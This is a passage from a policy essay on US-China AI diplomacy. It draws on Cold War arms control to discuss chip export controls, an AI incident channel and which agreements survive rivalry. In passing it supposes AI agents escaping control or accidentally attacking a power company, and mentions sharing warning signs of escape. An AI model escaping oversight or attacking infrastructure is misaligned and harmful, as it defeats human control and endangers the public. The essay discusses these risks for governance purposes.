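Chips, by contrast, largely determine who can build advanced AI. Sullivan defends the controls by calling chips an "input" to national security advantage that the United States should not hand to a competitor. If American and Chinese officials discuss limiting the most powerful models, China faces a second restriction on its ability to build advanced AI, which Washington already restricts. China therefore has a reason to ask for chips in return, or at least for a limit that burdens American companies more than Chinese ones.

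The separation was not complete in the Cold War either. The milling machines made Soviet submarines, including those carrying nuclear missiles, harder to find, while negotiators in 1987 were discussing a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons. Washington was withholding technology for the same forces it wanted to limit by treaty. But the Soviets already had enough submarines and missiles to bargain as equals. China also has good AI models, but it depends more than the Soviets did on what Washington is trying to cut off, which is computing power.

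The civilian loss is also bigger than it was under CoCom, which restricted computers and other civilian goods too, because AI changes hospitals and offices as well as weapons. That gives China more to resent. Labenz asked Sullivan whether ordinary Chinese people might think the United States wanted to deny them AI doctors. Sullivan said the United States did not want that and that he did not believe the controls would have that result.

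The comparison holds up best for accidents and worst for limits on development. A government does not need the other side's chips to report that an AI agent has escaped, and export controls don't change its interest in avoiding retaliation for something it never ordered.

### Who should run the controls and the talks?

If one office handles both competition and cooperation with a rival, its officials know how each policy affects the other. During the Cold War, for example, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, was one of the strongest advocates of tighter technology controls in the Reagan administration. Yet he and Robert Linhard of the White House also led the American delegation that settled the plan for Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in May 1987, according to the Reagan Library (1987). The centres were to exchange messages that might prevent a misunderstanding. Perle could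 agree to them without loosening the controls, and conservatives had little reason to suspect him of being soft on Moscow.

A rival may disclose less about its accidents to an office that handles both competition and cooperation, just as Chinese laboratories have reason to be careful with the Commerce Department. Chhabra's double role at Geneva and Bessent's in 2026 both carry this risk.

If separate offices handled safety talks and export licences, they could promise that safety information would not reach the people who decide on licences. But nobody might notice when the two offices' work conflicted. A negotiator might learn of a new export rule from the newspapers on the morning of a meeting. The safety office might also lack the authority to answer a complaint about the rule, so the other side would have to raise it with someone more senior. Under CoCom, the State Department coordinated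 American decisions on exceptions. The defence, commerce, energy and treasury departments took part, and the CIA advised. The secretary of state also negotiated arms agreements, so the offices could be separate while one person at the top saw the papers from both.

Leaders can protect a channel from departments that would rather close it or use it for something else. Kissinger and Dobrynin's private channel survived the mining of North Vietnam's harbours because both leaderships wanted the summit. In 2026 Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue on superintelligence, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Trump's backing helps while he is interested, but such protection can end quickly. Carter had made SALT II a major goal, but he put it aside within two weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

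| Arrangement | Cold War example | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office | Perle on controls and risk reduction | Knows what Washington can and cannot offer | The other side fears that safety reports will lead to sanctions |
| Separate offices | Licensing staff and arms negotiators | Can keep safety information away from licensing | One office surprises or undermines the other |
| Leaders' protection | Kissinger and Dobrynin | Can overrule a hostile department | Depends on the leaders' interest and time in office |

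A combination of measures would probably work best for AI. The leaders could declare that the incident channel stays open during disputes, and a separate permanent staff could run it. One senior official would oversee both that staff and the timing of new controls, but would not pass incident reports to BIS.

The risk reduction centres show how the permanent part might work. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed crisis centres in 1982, and the two governments signed the agreement on 15 September 1987, three days before the announcement on missiles. Reagan called the centres the first new direct channel between the capitals since the 1963 hotline (Reagan Library, 1987). *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a secure link that is always open and carries messages about arms treaties. Because the staff use it for routine business, they don't have to learn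 how it works during a crisis.

That routine later proved useful for a purpose its founders had not planned. The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* recounts that when the United States put its forces on high alert after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the American centre to tell Russia that the alert was not directed at it.

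An AI incident channel would have no treaty notifications to carry, so it could sit unused for months. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. The two governments could build this habit by sending weekly test messages and practising with invented incidents. They could also report small failures that are already public, which would give away almost nothing and show whether the other side replies.

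### Which agreements survive a rivalry?

In a passage that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, Donald Brennan, another early writer on arms control, proposed that an agreement should reduce existing dangers by more than the new risks it creates. Rivalry raises those new risks, because each government has to assume that the other will exploit whatever it learns. The invented figures below show how this affects different agreements.

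| Agreement | Danger removed | New risk between friends | New risk between rivals | Result between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Narrow prohibition | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Inspection of models | 6 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| Shared safety research | 5 | 1 | 7 | −2 |

Inspection would be the most valuable of the four between friends, with a result of +5, but it becomes one of the worst between rivals. Governments that distrust each other may therefore have to start with agreements that remove less danger.

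Rivals can keep warning each other while they compete because the sender also benefits. If a Chinese AI agent is accidentally attacking an American power company, Beijing wants Washington to know that it did not order the attack. Beijing can say so without explaining how the agent works.

A narrow prohibition survives if each government would be reluctant to do what it forbids anyway. The Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons is one example. The restraint on using poison gas in the Second World War was another, under far worse conditions. A ban on AI-assisted cyberattacks would be much weaker because both governments have reasons to carry out such attacks and the victim may never learn who was responsible.

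Inspections under the INF Treaty, the obvious counterexample to the claim about inspection, probably carried less risk than inspections of an AI model would. According to Reagan's *Statement on the Proposed Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the United States presented detailed inspection procedures on 14 September 1987, and the Soviets had already accepted several US demands in principle. Inspectors from each country later visited the other's bases, but they were checking missiles that both had promised to destroy, so most of what they learned would soon be of little military use. In the table's terms, the new risk might have been 2 instead of 8. Inspectors of an AI model would be looking at something its owner wanted to keep and improve, so they might do better to start with something less sensitive, such as the number of chips in a data centre.

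Nixon thought governments could safely keep scientific exchanges separate from their disputes. That is difficult with AI, because research meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably would reduce accidents at a Chinese company but also make the agent more useful to the Chinese army. An American official could reasonably refuse to share that method and still agree to share a list of warning signs that an agent is about to escape.
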